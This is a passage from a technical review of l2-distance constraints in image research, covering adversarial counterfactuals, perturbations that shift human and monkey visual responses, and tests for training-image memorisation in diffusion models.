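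x^(t) = the valid image z that maximises p_t(z), subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

where p_t is the classifier's confidence in class t. This is exactly a targeted attack, and it explains something only if the changes are meaningful.

A robust classifier can still be too confident about images that show none of its classes. Augustin and colleagues therefore also train on perturbed photographs from outside the classes and ask for equal probabilities on them. On such photographs, average confidence fell from 55.8% with ordinary adversarial training to 33.9%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.8% to 93.5%, and robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 stayed at about 70%. (The training radii for the CIFAR-10 images differed, which may account for some of the gain in clean accuracy.)

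Yin and colleagues compared counterfactuals from this method with their own by calculating the FID between the edited images and real images of the target class. The older classifier reached 89% confidence at a radius of 8, with an FID of 43.18. Theirs reached similar confidence at a radius of 4, with an FID of 25.53.

Both methods explain only the robust classifier that made the image, but people usually want explanations of the ordinary classifier they already use. One solution from 2022 uses a diffusion model to keep the image plausible and a second, robust classifier to steer the ordinary one's gradient.

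In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use a different distance measure instead. They start with a path from the original to a real example of the target class that passes only through images a generator can produce. They shorten this path, measuring each step by the l2 distance between a robust network's activations, and then move its endpoint closer to the original while keeping the new label.

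They compared this method with an older one that penalises pixel distance, using animal photographs. The older method changed 98% of labels and stayed closer in pixel l2 distance, but its images looked adversarial. Its FID was 18.5, rising to 50.1 when a robust network supplied the features. The new method changed 95% of labels, and its corresponding FIDs were 8.3 and 9.1. The robust-feature FID naturally favours a method that optimises robust features, although the evaluation used a different robust network.

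### Inverting a representation

The search can also try to match another image's internal representation. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, start from a seed image s and change it to minimise

‖f(s) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂

where f gives the activations just before the final layer and x is a target image from another class. They set no radius in pixel space. With ordinary networks, the result looks almost exactly like the seed, even though the network represents it much like the target. With networks trained at a radius of 3, parts of the target appear. In one example, two robust networks added a fish's fins and texture but not its dark background, which suggests that they mainly relied on the fish itself.

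Researchers can also use these images to test whether different networks use the same features. As robustness increased, networks agreed more often about each other's inverted images but less often about ordinary photographs. Robust networks therefore share some features without making the same decisions, and an image made with one is not a reliable guide to all the others. Finding out whether people see the same content in these images requires tests on human viewers.

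### Pictures from ordinary networks

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, challenge the idea that the network has to be robust. They made recognisable pictures with ordinary CLIP models by changing how the search represents the image. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it adjusts a stack of images P_r at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(P_r) )

The search makes CLIP's representations of the image x and a written description more similar. It takes 100 steps and averages the gradient over randomly shifted and noisy copies of x.

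Unlike an l2 ball in pixel space, the stack favours broad changes over fine noise. The single value in each colour channel of the 1 × 1 image affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If every pixel has the same small gradient, the sum is large and the whole picture changes quickly, but if the gradients alternate in sign, as they do for fine noise, they mostly cancel.

Searching pixels directly with the same models produced images that looked like noise. Adding shifts, noise and several CLIP models to the search gave some structure, and adding the stack gave coherent scenes. So the noisy images that ordinary networks produce are partly a result of the search method, and robust training is one of several ways to suppress the noise. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models still made poor generators, for no obvious reason. They also had to lower the score for "Optical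 Character Recognition", because otherwise the description would appear as text in the picture, much like the labels in the over-optimised generator's turtle images.

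## What do small l2 changes to images do to people?

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually assume that a person would give every image in the l2 ball the same label. Two observations about photographs seemed to support this. People still recognise objects under random noise with an l2 length of up to 30, and perturbations made with ordinary networks hardly change what people report. But random noise is a weak test, because it will almost always miss the directions that change an image's meaning if there are only a few of them. In an image of 150,528 values, a random perturbation of length 30 typically moves the image by only 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.08 along any one direction.

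In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD on robust networks to look for small l2 changes that would alter the category people see in an image, then showed people the changed images.

### Changing the category people report

The photographs came from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The guide models were four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three adversarially trained with l2 balls of radius 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, PGD searched for one perturbation that moved the guide's prediction away from the correct category, and for eight more that each moved it towards a different one of the other categories.

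The 119 participants worked online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose one of nine buttons, whose positions changed on every trial. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle. Gaziv and colleagues used mistakes on these trials to measure how often a participant answered carelessly, and corrected the results for it.

At a radius of 30, perturbations from the radius-3 guide moved about 90% of reports away from the original category. Someone guessing at random among the nine buttons would also miss it 89% of the time, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether people saw a different animal or nothing recognisable. With targeted images, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance, so they often did see a different animal.

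Perturbations from the ordinary guide had little effect on people and no targeted effect. The radius-1 guide was much less effective than the radius-3 guide. The radius-10 guide could also direct people to a chosen category, but it disrupted their reports less than the radius-3 guide did at the same perturbation size. The researchers also tried blending each photograph with a random one from the target category, again within a radius of 30. This didn't work either, which is unsurprising because typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart and the blend covers less than a quarter of that distance.

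The disruption was largely the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't seem to depend on a brief glimpse. It also doesn't depend much on the starting image. Targeted changes succeeded 55% of the time on miscellaneous pictures from the internet and 70% of the time on pure noise, though for some categories the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. Some trials targeted two categories at once, and the resulting pictures often merged features of both animals.

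Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network that had the same design and training as the guide model but started from a different random seed. Comparing people with the guide model itself would be unfair, because the perturbations are computed from its gradients and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people at the same rate as the second network. The gap was far wider when the perturbations came from an ordinary network. These disrupted a second ordinary network trained from a different seed but left people almost unaffected.

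### What this does to the assumption about small balls

A radius of 30 is ten times the usual ImageNet radius and allows an RMS change of about 20 grey levels, which is easy to see. The result therefore doesn't show that changes within the usual radius can alter what people take an image to show. With the radius-3 guide, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only once the radius reached about 9.

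The effect of random noise on people doesn't show how other changes of the same l2 size will affect them. An l2 ball of radius 30 around a photograph is small compared with the distance between photographs, and nearly every point in it looks like the original with some grain added. Yet for most photographs in the experiment, the ball also contained an image that people put in another category. PGD finds such images automatically for almost any starting image. A classifier that gave one answer throughout the ball would therefore often disagree with people, as the overly insensitive MNIST models did.

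Gaziv and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds, because a better model of human vision might find smaller perturbations. They don't claim that every photograph has every other category nearby, and the 60% figure suggests that some targets can't be reached at this radius. They also tested only one network design.

### Helping people learn categories

The same search can make a picture easier to recognise if it raises the score of the correct category. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) first tested this on familiar animals. They showed people photographs from 16 categories for only 17 milliseconds each, which kept accuracy on the originals down to 75%. Accuracy was 84% on images that PGD had changed, within an l2 radius of 20, to raise a robust network's score for the true category. Three standard tools for correcting contrast and lighting had no significant effect,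 although they changed the images more (average l2 distances of 26, 43 and 106).

People also categorized unmodified photographs correctly more often when a robust network's score for the true category was higher.

L-WISE uses both findings to teach unfamiliar categories. Learners see 128 training images, with the correct answer shown after each one, and then 40 unmodified test images without feedback. The training is split into eight blocks. Images in the first block come from the tenth that the network ranks as easiest, and PGD enhances them within a radius of 8. The radius halves with each block and drops to zero after the sixth, while the difficulty limit rises until all images are allowed. Most of the experiments replaced the category names with random Greek ones to keep learners from using prior knowledge.

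Talbot and colleagues recruited 521 people across all their experiments, with about 30 in most groups. The learning tasks were to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and benign from precancerous colon tissue. L-WISE shortened training by 20% to 23%. It also raised the margin above chance by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. These gains are relative, so the 58% for moths means that accuracy rose from 47% to 60%, where guessing gives 25%.

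For two of the tasks, they also tested the parts of the method separately. "Shuffled" means the same kind of images appeared, but not in order from easy to hard.

| Training | Moths: accuracy | Moths: minutes | Skin lesions: accuracy | Skin lesions: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Enhanced images | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Enhanced images, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
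| Easier images | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Easier images, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Both (L-WISE) | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

Enhancement alone gave most of the gain, so people can learn from perturbed images and apply what they learned to normal ones. But training on a shuffled set of easier images, with no perturbations, worked equally well. The group trained with the full method was not significantly more accurate than either of these groups, though it was 5% to 6% faster than the next fastest group. A teacher who cares only about accuracy might therefore need only the network's difficulty scores, without perturbing the images.

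The medical uses also carry risks. With large radii, enhanced pictures of benign moles all tended towards smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, so enhancing them towards "melanoma" may teach learners only what melanoma looks like on pale skin. The learners were novices tested straight after training, so we can't tell from these experiments how long the advantage lasts or whether trainee doctors would benefit.

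### Steering neurons in monkeys

A button press is a coarse measure of what an image does to the brain. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues measured the effect on neurons directly in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). They recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition, in three macaques. Each of the six experiments used around ten recording sites, and each site picked up several neighbouring neurons.

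On the first day of a two-day experiment, the monkey saw more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 (training radius 2) to predict each site's response and used it to perturb a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey the new photographs with and without the perturbations.

The constraint in this search applies to the brain's response instead of the pixels. Let Δ be the predicted change in the responses of n sites, and let u be a unit vector for the intended pattern of change, such as "raise site 3 only". The search increases Δ·u while a very heavy penalty enforces

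‖Δ − (Δ·u)u‖₂ / √(n − 1) ≤ b

The left side is the RMS size of the unintended change. The budget b was between 0.1σ and 0.5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. The published procedure does not project onto a ball in pixel space, although the researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible.

When the search targeted arbitrary patterns across ten sites, responses shifted by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction. This was 2.6 times the unintended change, or 4.9 times after averaging over images, which partly cancels the side effects. These are large effects, since a range of 4σ covers nearly all of a site's normal responses. When the search targeted single sites, responses at three example sites rose by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ. One of these sites normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, and averaged 514 with the perturbed images.

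The model predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the monkeys showed. It also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so each image needed its own search. The method still worked in a rough imitation of natural viewing, where the monkeys saw eight successive crops of a scene for about 180 milliseconds each. However, IT cortex contains roughly ten million neurons, and control over ten sites is weak evidence about the rest. The experiments also didn't measure whether the monkeys perceived anything different.

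In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether robust training is necessary for this by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one in two macaques. Both networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from a predicted weak response to a predicted strong one, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual firing at five sites per animal. The correlation was 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one in one monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the other. The sample is small, but the difference is large and appears in both animals.

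### Local coding axes in models of the human brain

McNeal and Ratan Murty looked for the same difference in models of human brain responses. They fitted 14 ordinary networks and several robust ones to existing brain scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. A model's local coding axis is the direction in pixel space along which its predicted response changes fastest, which for a single response is the gradient.

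The models predicted the scans about equally well, but within an l2 radius of 5, PGD could push the ordinary models' predictions far outside the normal range. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The axes of different ordinary models were close to perpendicular, and a perturbation made with one hardly affected the others. Perturbations made with robust models carried over better. At radii large enough to have a strong effect, they also changed the picture in ways that fit the brain region. For example, they made part of an image more face-like to raise the predicted response of the face region.

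The robust models all shared the ResNet-50 design, which may partly explain the better transfer between them. The study involved no new brain scans, so it shows only what the models predict about brain responses.

McNeal and Ratan Murty count sensitivity to imperceptible changes as a fault in a brain model because, they argue, the brain should ignore such changes. But the macaque recordings show IT neurons responding strongly to changes that people can barely see. Brain scans average over many neurons, so the brain's overall response could be insensitive to these changes even if individual neurons are not. Still, a model that is insensitive to them is not necessarily more accurate.

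### Requiring a minimum distance

All these searches limit how far the image or the response may stray. One can also turn the constraint round and demand that the image end up at least a set distance away while the network's answer stays the same:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

Borji proposed this in 2022, and Nie and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula independently in 2025. The search lowers the loss for the correct label and, whenever the perturbation is too short, stretches it:

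δ ← δ · max(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

Any other photograph of the same kind of object would satisfy the constraint, but a gradient search finds a different kind of image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports that objects dissolve into coloured noise while the network keeps its original answer with almost complete confidence. The new study tested whether people do worse than the network on these images.

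Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images or answered "cannot tell". The table compares their accuracy with that of a second network not used in the search. The "noise" columns give results for random noise of the same l2 length. The attacked network is right on every image because Borji kept only the successful searches, though the search almost never failed.

| l2 distance | People | People, noise | Second network | Second network, noise |
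|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 97% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 49% | 15% |

At a distance of 16 (an RMS change of 74 grey levels), people gave up on most images. They did just as badly with random noise, so their failure needs no special explanation. The pilot collected only 12 to 23 answers for each distance, too few to show whether images found by the search are easier or harder for people than noise. Surprisingly, the network's confidence didn't change, even when people couldn't identify the picture.

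On CIFAR-10, the second network did much better on the searched images than on images with noise, so the searched images still contain some usable information about the object. On ImageNet photographs, the result was the opposite. At the largest distance, CLIP recognised 33% of the searched images and 61% of those with noise of equal size.

Adversarial training gave no protection. A network with 45% robust accuracy kept its answer on every image, as an undefended one did. This fits the MNIST results, where robust networks were also insensitive to changes outside the training ball. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of ordinary images flagged all of them, but it flagged none once Borji added that comparison to the search objective.

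Images that are far apart but get the same answer from a network can still be recognisable. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of pixels, which keeps the results closer to natural pictures. They maximised the distance from a reference image while trying to preserve the response of one class unit in a robust ResNet-50. The average distance was 271, about twice that between typical photographs, and the response fell by only 34%.

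Twenty-five people then sorted images of this kind into 12 categories. They recognised images from the robust network more often than images from an ordinary one. The advantage shrank when the search maximised distance in the network's deeper layers instead of in pixels. Robust training therefore seems to bring a network's tolerance for simple changes, such as brightness and contrast, closer to people's, but to do less for changes of pose or viewpoint.

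### Where robust networks and people part ways

People follow a robust network's perturbations. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether people also agree with such a network's categories in general, using images on which two robust networks confidently disagree. They too searched the inputs of an image generator, keeping its noise vector inside an l2 ball of radius 11.5. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers for 1,008 such images.

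Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks had to average 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agrees with a person, the other doesn't. Individual networks could still have scored well above or below that, but none stood out. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues found that if people's judgements had followed one of the networks, it would have scored at least 85%.

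Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer estimate of ordinary agreement between networks and people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust did not agree with people more often.

The two sets of results are compatible. PGD on a robust network starts from an image and makes changes that people also respond to, while a search for disagreement looks for images that at least one network must get wrong. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only near natural images and doesn't directly teach it where categories should end farther away. Their networks were all developed for l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, so agreement could differ for l2-trained networks, which Gaziv and colleagues found significantly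 better at steering people towards a chosen category.

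## How far is a generated image from a reference image, and what does the distance show?

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly. A simple test counts a generated image as a copy if it lies inside a ball centred on the training image. The result depends heavily on which distance measure and radius are chosen.

### Extraction, memorisation and reconstruction

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a work that later papers usually cite as Carlini et al., gave the best-known version of the test. They call a training image x extractable from a model if some efficient algorithm, which has the model but not x, can produce an image x̂ with

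d(x, x̂) ≤ τ

Here τ is the threshold (δ in the paper), and d is normally RMS distance. The distance is 0 between identical images and 1 between an all-black image and an all-white one.

Under their second definition, eidetic memorisation, an image is k-eidetically memorised if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within τ of it. A low k is usually more worrying, because a model that reproduces a photograph that appeared only once in its training data has stored that photograph. A model can be expected to learn a logo that appears thousands of times, though the logo may still be under copyright.

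Nasr and colleagues take this distance from *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) and don't cite Mądry and colleagues. The copy test uses an l2 ball, as adversarial robustness does, but it doesn't involve PGD. No paper seems to credit Mądry's group with such a test.

Balle and colleagues studied an attacker who knows every training image of a classifier except one and tries to recover the missing image from the classifier's weights. The attacker trains thousands of similar classifiers, each with a different known image in place of the missing one, and then trains another network to reconstruct that image from the classifier's weights. The attack worked on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

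To say when a training procedure resists such attacks, let the missing image Z come from a distribution π that represents what the attacker already knows. The procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every set of other training images,

P[ d(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η ] ≤ γ

where θ is the trained model. No attack then lands within η of the missing image with a probability above γ.

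How reassuring a given γ is depends on how well the attacker could do without the model. Balle and colleagues define κ as the largest probability that π assigns to any ball of radius η, which is the success rate of the best guess made without the model. If half of the possible images are clear skies, a plain blue rectangle may be close to many of them without revealing anything.

They then prove that differential privacy limits how much the model can improve an attacker's chance of success over a blind guess. With privacy parameter p (usually written ε), changing one training image changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most eᵖ. The attacker's success rate is therefore at most κeᵖ, where κ is the success rate of a blind guess. If κ is 1 in 10,000 and p is 3, the limit is about 0.2%.

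Balle and colleagues call the choice of distance and threshold a "policy question", because it depends on what would harm someone. A reconstruction that makes a car's number plate legible can violate the owner's privacy even if the rest of the picture is wrong and the RMS distance is large.

### Copies in 175 million images

Stable Diffusion is an open text-to-image model trained on 160 million images. Generators are more likely to reproduce images that appear repeatedly in their training data, so Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all.

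They first looked for captions that kept producing the same picture from different random noise, flagging a caption if at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical to one another. Plain RMS distance grouped together too many pictures that merely shared a grey background, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. If two pictures differ by 0.35 in one tile and agree everywhere else, their overall RMS distance is only 0.35/√16 ≈ 0.09, but their tile distance is 0.35.

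Next, Nasr and colleagues compared the flagged outputs with the training images. Ninety-four training images had an output within an RMS distance of 0.15. They also inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye and found what they describe as 13 further near-copies that the threshold had missed. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.

Either figure is about 0.03% of the captions tried, and the rate for ordinary training images is probably much lower. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and an attempt to extract the 10,000 most unusual images found no copies. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. It also reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual ones, and those 3 each appeared only once in its data.

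### What fits inside a radius of 0.15

The table compares the copy threshold with some distances from earlier sections. The last column gives each value as an l2 distance for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Change or threshold | RMS distance | Grey levels | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual adversarial radius on ImageNet | 0.008 | 2 | 3 |
| Saving as a JPEG at quality 50, on average | 0.02 | 5 | 8 |
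| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple | 0.049 | 12 | 19 |
| Perturbations that made people report another animal | 0.077 | 20 | 30 |
| Threshold for near-duplicates in the training data | 0.1 | 26 | 39 |
| Threshold for a copy | 0.15 | 38 | 58 |
| From a generated portrait of Barack Obama to the nearest training images | above 0.3 | above 76 | above 116 |

The copy threshold is about 19 times the usual adversarial radius. It has to be large enough to include copies that have been blurred, compressed or changed in contrast, while the adversarial radius has to be small enough that the correct label never changes within it.

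An image can therefore count as a copy even though people see a different object in it. The perturbed photographs that Gaziv and colleagues showed to people were only half the threshold distance from the originals. A picture can also count as a copy after part of it has been replaced. Unrelated pixel values typically differ by about 0.35 (RMS), so new content can fill 18% of a picture before the overall distance reaches 0.15. Whether such a picture should count as a copy depends on the purpose. It plainly reuses the original photograph, which may be what matters to a photographer, but it no longer shows the same thing.

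Shifting an exact copy sideways by one pixel can also move it outside the ball. If the image has vertical black and white stripes 40 pixels wide, the shift changes one column in 40, so the RMS distance is √(1/40) ≈ 0.158.

The Obama portrait is recognisable but isn't close to any single photograph. Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow definition and point out that such pictures can still harm someone's privacy.

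### Skies, landscapes and relative distance

In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the obvious reference for each output was the training image whose caption produced it. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks, calls this kind of attack targeted, while an untargeted attack tries to recover any training image. Untargeted attacks make far more comparisons, so more pairs are close by accident.

Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million images and compared each with the whole training set. Even with a strict distance threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. SSIM and distances between CLIP embeddings didn't reliably separate copies from other images either.

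They solved this by asking whether the nearest training image was unusually near:

r = d(x̂, x) / (0.5 × average distance from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images)

One generated image of a sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. If the nearest 50 average 0.07 away, r is 1.7. A copied image was slightly farther from its source, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away, which makes r about 0.7. Using this measure, Nasr and colleagues found 1,280 different copied images across all 16 models, or 2.5% of CIFAR-10. In a million outputs each, two published diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, and five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150 each.

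Relative distance can miss copies of training images that have duplicates. If a picture occurs 50 times in the training data, a perfect copy is equally close to all 50, so by this measure it looks no more unusual than a picture of the sky. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) counts an output as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A single duplicate makes that rule fail, so anyone using it should remove duplicates first.

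The measure doesn't fully solve the problem of plain images either. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) ranked 5,000 outputs of a CIFAR-10 model by relative distance. The ten with the lowest scores were mostly blurry images of nearly one colour, which reproduced no specific feature of any training image. Dividing the images into patches and taking the largest distance gave much the same result. But at the copying rates of the two published diffusion models, a sample this small would contain only one or two distinct copies, so most of the ten had to be something else. The ranking does show that plain images are the first false alarms to expect.

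Plain images may also be easier for a model to reproduce. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (Hasegawa and Yasuda, 2025) surrounds each training image with a tiny sphere of points and follows the points as the diffusion process turns them into noise. The more the sphere expands, the larger the share of random starting noise that should lead back to that image. The spheres around the 1,280 images expanded more on average than those around the others. But some spheres around images outside that list also expanded a lot, and these images were often of a single colour or showed a small object on a simple background. So when a generated sky closely matches a training image, pixel distance can't show whether the model memorised the image or the match is a coincidence.

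One response is to add a second check. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) first selects CIFAR-10 outputs by pixel distance, then compares the features a neural network extracts from each pair. *PDFed* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2024) sets a separate threshold for each class, half a standard deviation below the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour. If those distances are normally distributed, about 31% of the training images have a neighbour closer than the threshold, so the first stage is deliberately loose. A second network then examines each pair that passes.

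### A random border as a key

Kriplani and colleagues proposed SolidMark to avoid comparing pictures. Before training, the developer gives every image a grey border with a random brightness between 0 and 1. After training, the model receives the image without its border and has to fill the border in. The right brightness can't be worked out from the picture, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have stored something about that particular image.

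A random guess is sometimes right too. If the guess and the true brightness are both uniformly random between 0 and 1, the probability that they differ by at most t is 2t − t². The table compares this probability with the counts that Kriplani and colleagues report for two models.

| Images tested | Tolerance t | Matches reported | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 10,000 images | 0.1 | 1,879 | 1,900 |
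| STL-10, 10,000 images | 0.05 | 977 | 975 |
| STL-10, 10,000 images | 0.005 | 81 | 100 |
| CelebA, 5,000 images | 0.1 | 924 | 950 |
| CelebA, 5,000 images | 0.05 | 466 | 488 |
| CelebA, 5,000 images | 0.005 | 37 | 50 |

The models did no better than guessing on these two collections. Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that some matches are accidental, but they present the CelebA counts as evidence that the method works on models without captions, and the counts don't support that claim. A version of Stable Diffusion that they fine-tuned on 5,000 images did somewhat better, with 1,085 matches at a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 950 expected by chance if they tested each image once.

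This also weakens the finding that four techniques for reducing memorisation had no meaningful effect. If most of the matches are accidental, the count can't fall much, however well a technique works. The idea of a random key is still sound, but the evaluator has to subtract the chance rate. The method also can't test an existing model, since the borders have to be there during training.

### Copy-detection embeddings

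A generator may copy the objects and layout of a photograph while shifting, cropping or recolouring them. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2024) distinguishes this object-level copying from pixel-level copying. The standard tool for detecting object-level copying is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network that turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to edited versions of the same picture.

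The SSCD score s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the squared l2 distance is 2 − 2s, so a threshold on the score also defines an l2 ball, but in embedding space. A score of at least 0.5 means an l2 distance of at most 1, and a score of at least 0.85 means a distance of at most about 0.55.

Chen and colleagues represent the copy test as a sphere around the training image and steer the generator out whenever an output falls inside it. They report that this removes every case of memorisation with little loss of quality. But an output that is far enough from the training image under one measure may still be too close under another, and an embedding network can have the same weaknesses as the perceptual distances that PGD defeated.

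Researchers disagree about the right SSCD threshold, partly because it depends on the kind of image. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a threshold of 0.7 for separating near-exact copies from outputs that copy only a template. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) started from a threshold of 0.6, which earlier work had used for varied photographs. Because embryos look alike, the researchers raised it to 0.85 after checking how edited copies of real images scored and comparing pairs by eye.

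*LCMem* (2025) compared SSCD with pixel measures and other networks. SSCD ranked an image and its distorted copy above a random unrelated pair 99.6% of the time, but the figure fell to 74.9% for different images of the same subject. Even for copies, 99.6% overstates how well SSCD would work in a search through a large collection, which has to reject the most similar unrelated image rather than a random one. At a threshold strict enough for that, SSCD found 48.7% of the copies.

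Measures can also identify different training images as the source. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) applied five measures to the same generated image and candidates. LPIPS favoured similar colour and texture, SSIM favoured similar brightness and local structure, and a method that matches distinctive points favoured rigid shapes, so each gave a different best match.

A single score for the whole image also hides partial copies, such as a copied background behind a new product. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) tested methods for marking the memorised parts of an output. With the threshold that worked best overall, one earlier method marked at least one pixel in nearly 90% of the images with no memorised region.

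### Comparing with controls

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) argues that the main weakness of all these measures is that they lack a comparison group. Without one, nobody knows how often an image that the model hasn't memorised would get the same score.

They took 61 images that an early version of Stable Diffusion, v1.4, is known to reproduce, along with control images from the same web collection that it had not memorised. For each image, they generated outputs from prompts and calculated the median SSCD similarity between these outputs and the image. With N controls, an image's p-value is

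p = (1 + number of controls with at least the same similarity) / (N + 1)

An image that beats all 300 controls has a p-value of 1/301, or 0.3%. Testing 61 images at a 5% level would produce about three false alarms if the model had memorised none of them. Majhi and Bagchi therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the images it flags below 5%. It flagged 36 of the 61 images.

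The controls have to go through the same process as the suspected cases. Outputs usually resemble their source more than they resemble random images, because the caption describes the source. Testing only for this greater resemblance gave 596 false discoveries among 2,365 controls.

A fixed rule that flags an image if any output has a similarity above 0.5 picked 39 of the 61 images and one output among the 2,365 controls. Thirty of those 39 images were also on Majhi and Bagchi's list. The lists differ partly because the rule uses the highest similarity, while Majhi and Bagchi use the median, which misses images that the model copies only occasionally. When they calibrated the highest similarity against controls in the same way, about 46 of the 61 images passed.

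The choice between the median and the maximum changes how well techniques against copying appear to work.

| Technique | Images with any output above 0.5 | Images accepted by the calibrated median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 36 |
| Random words in the prompt | 22 | 11 |
| Random numbers in the prompt | 22 | 10 |
| Rescaling the model's attention to the prompt | 17 | 6 |
| Optimising the prompt's embedding, two settings | 21 and 9 | 0 and 0 |

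Optimising the embedding stops copying entirely when measured by the median. But up to 21 images still have at least one output above 0.5, and even one copy may matter to the owner of a photograph.

Pixel distance alone would have missed most of this copying. Of 1,826 outputs from prompts known to trigger memorised images, only 39 were pixel-level copies, and they came from five images. The rest mostly reproduced the layout.

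Majhi and Bagchi also tested whole models, using training images and similar images that the models had never seen. They randomly relabelled the two groups many times and checked whether the outputs were nearest to the real training images more often than to the relabelled ones. Of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, 7 produced outputs that were nearest to a training image more often than chance would explain. The test gave no false alarms when it counted only outputs within a very small distance of an image. A model's outputs can therefore be closer to its training data than chance would explain without copying any of it, so a test for copying has to count only very close pairs.

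Most of the evidence concerns old generators. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* explains that researchers keep using 500 known prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 because newer models have no such collection. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, from November 2026, still uses those prompts, along with Stable Diffusion v2.0. How often the leading generators of 2026 copy their training data is therefore largely unknown.

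### From resemblance to copying

A small distance shows that a generated image resembles the reference image, but the resemblance may have a cause other than training on the reference. To test whether training on an image makes a difference, one can compare a model that trained on it with one that didn't. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had diffusion models fill it in. The results were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on that image. Skill at guessing the hidden half from the visible half can't explain this difference, because both models could guess equally well.

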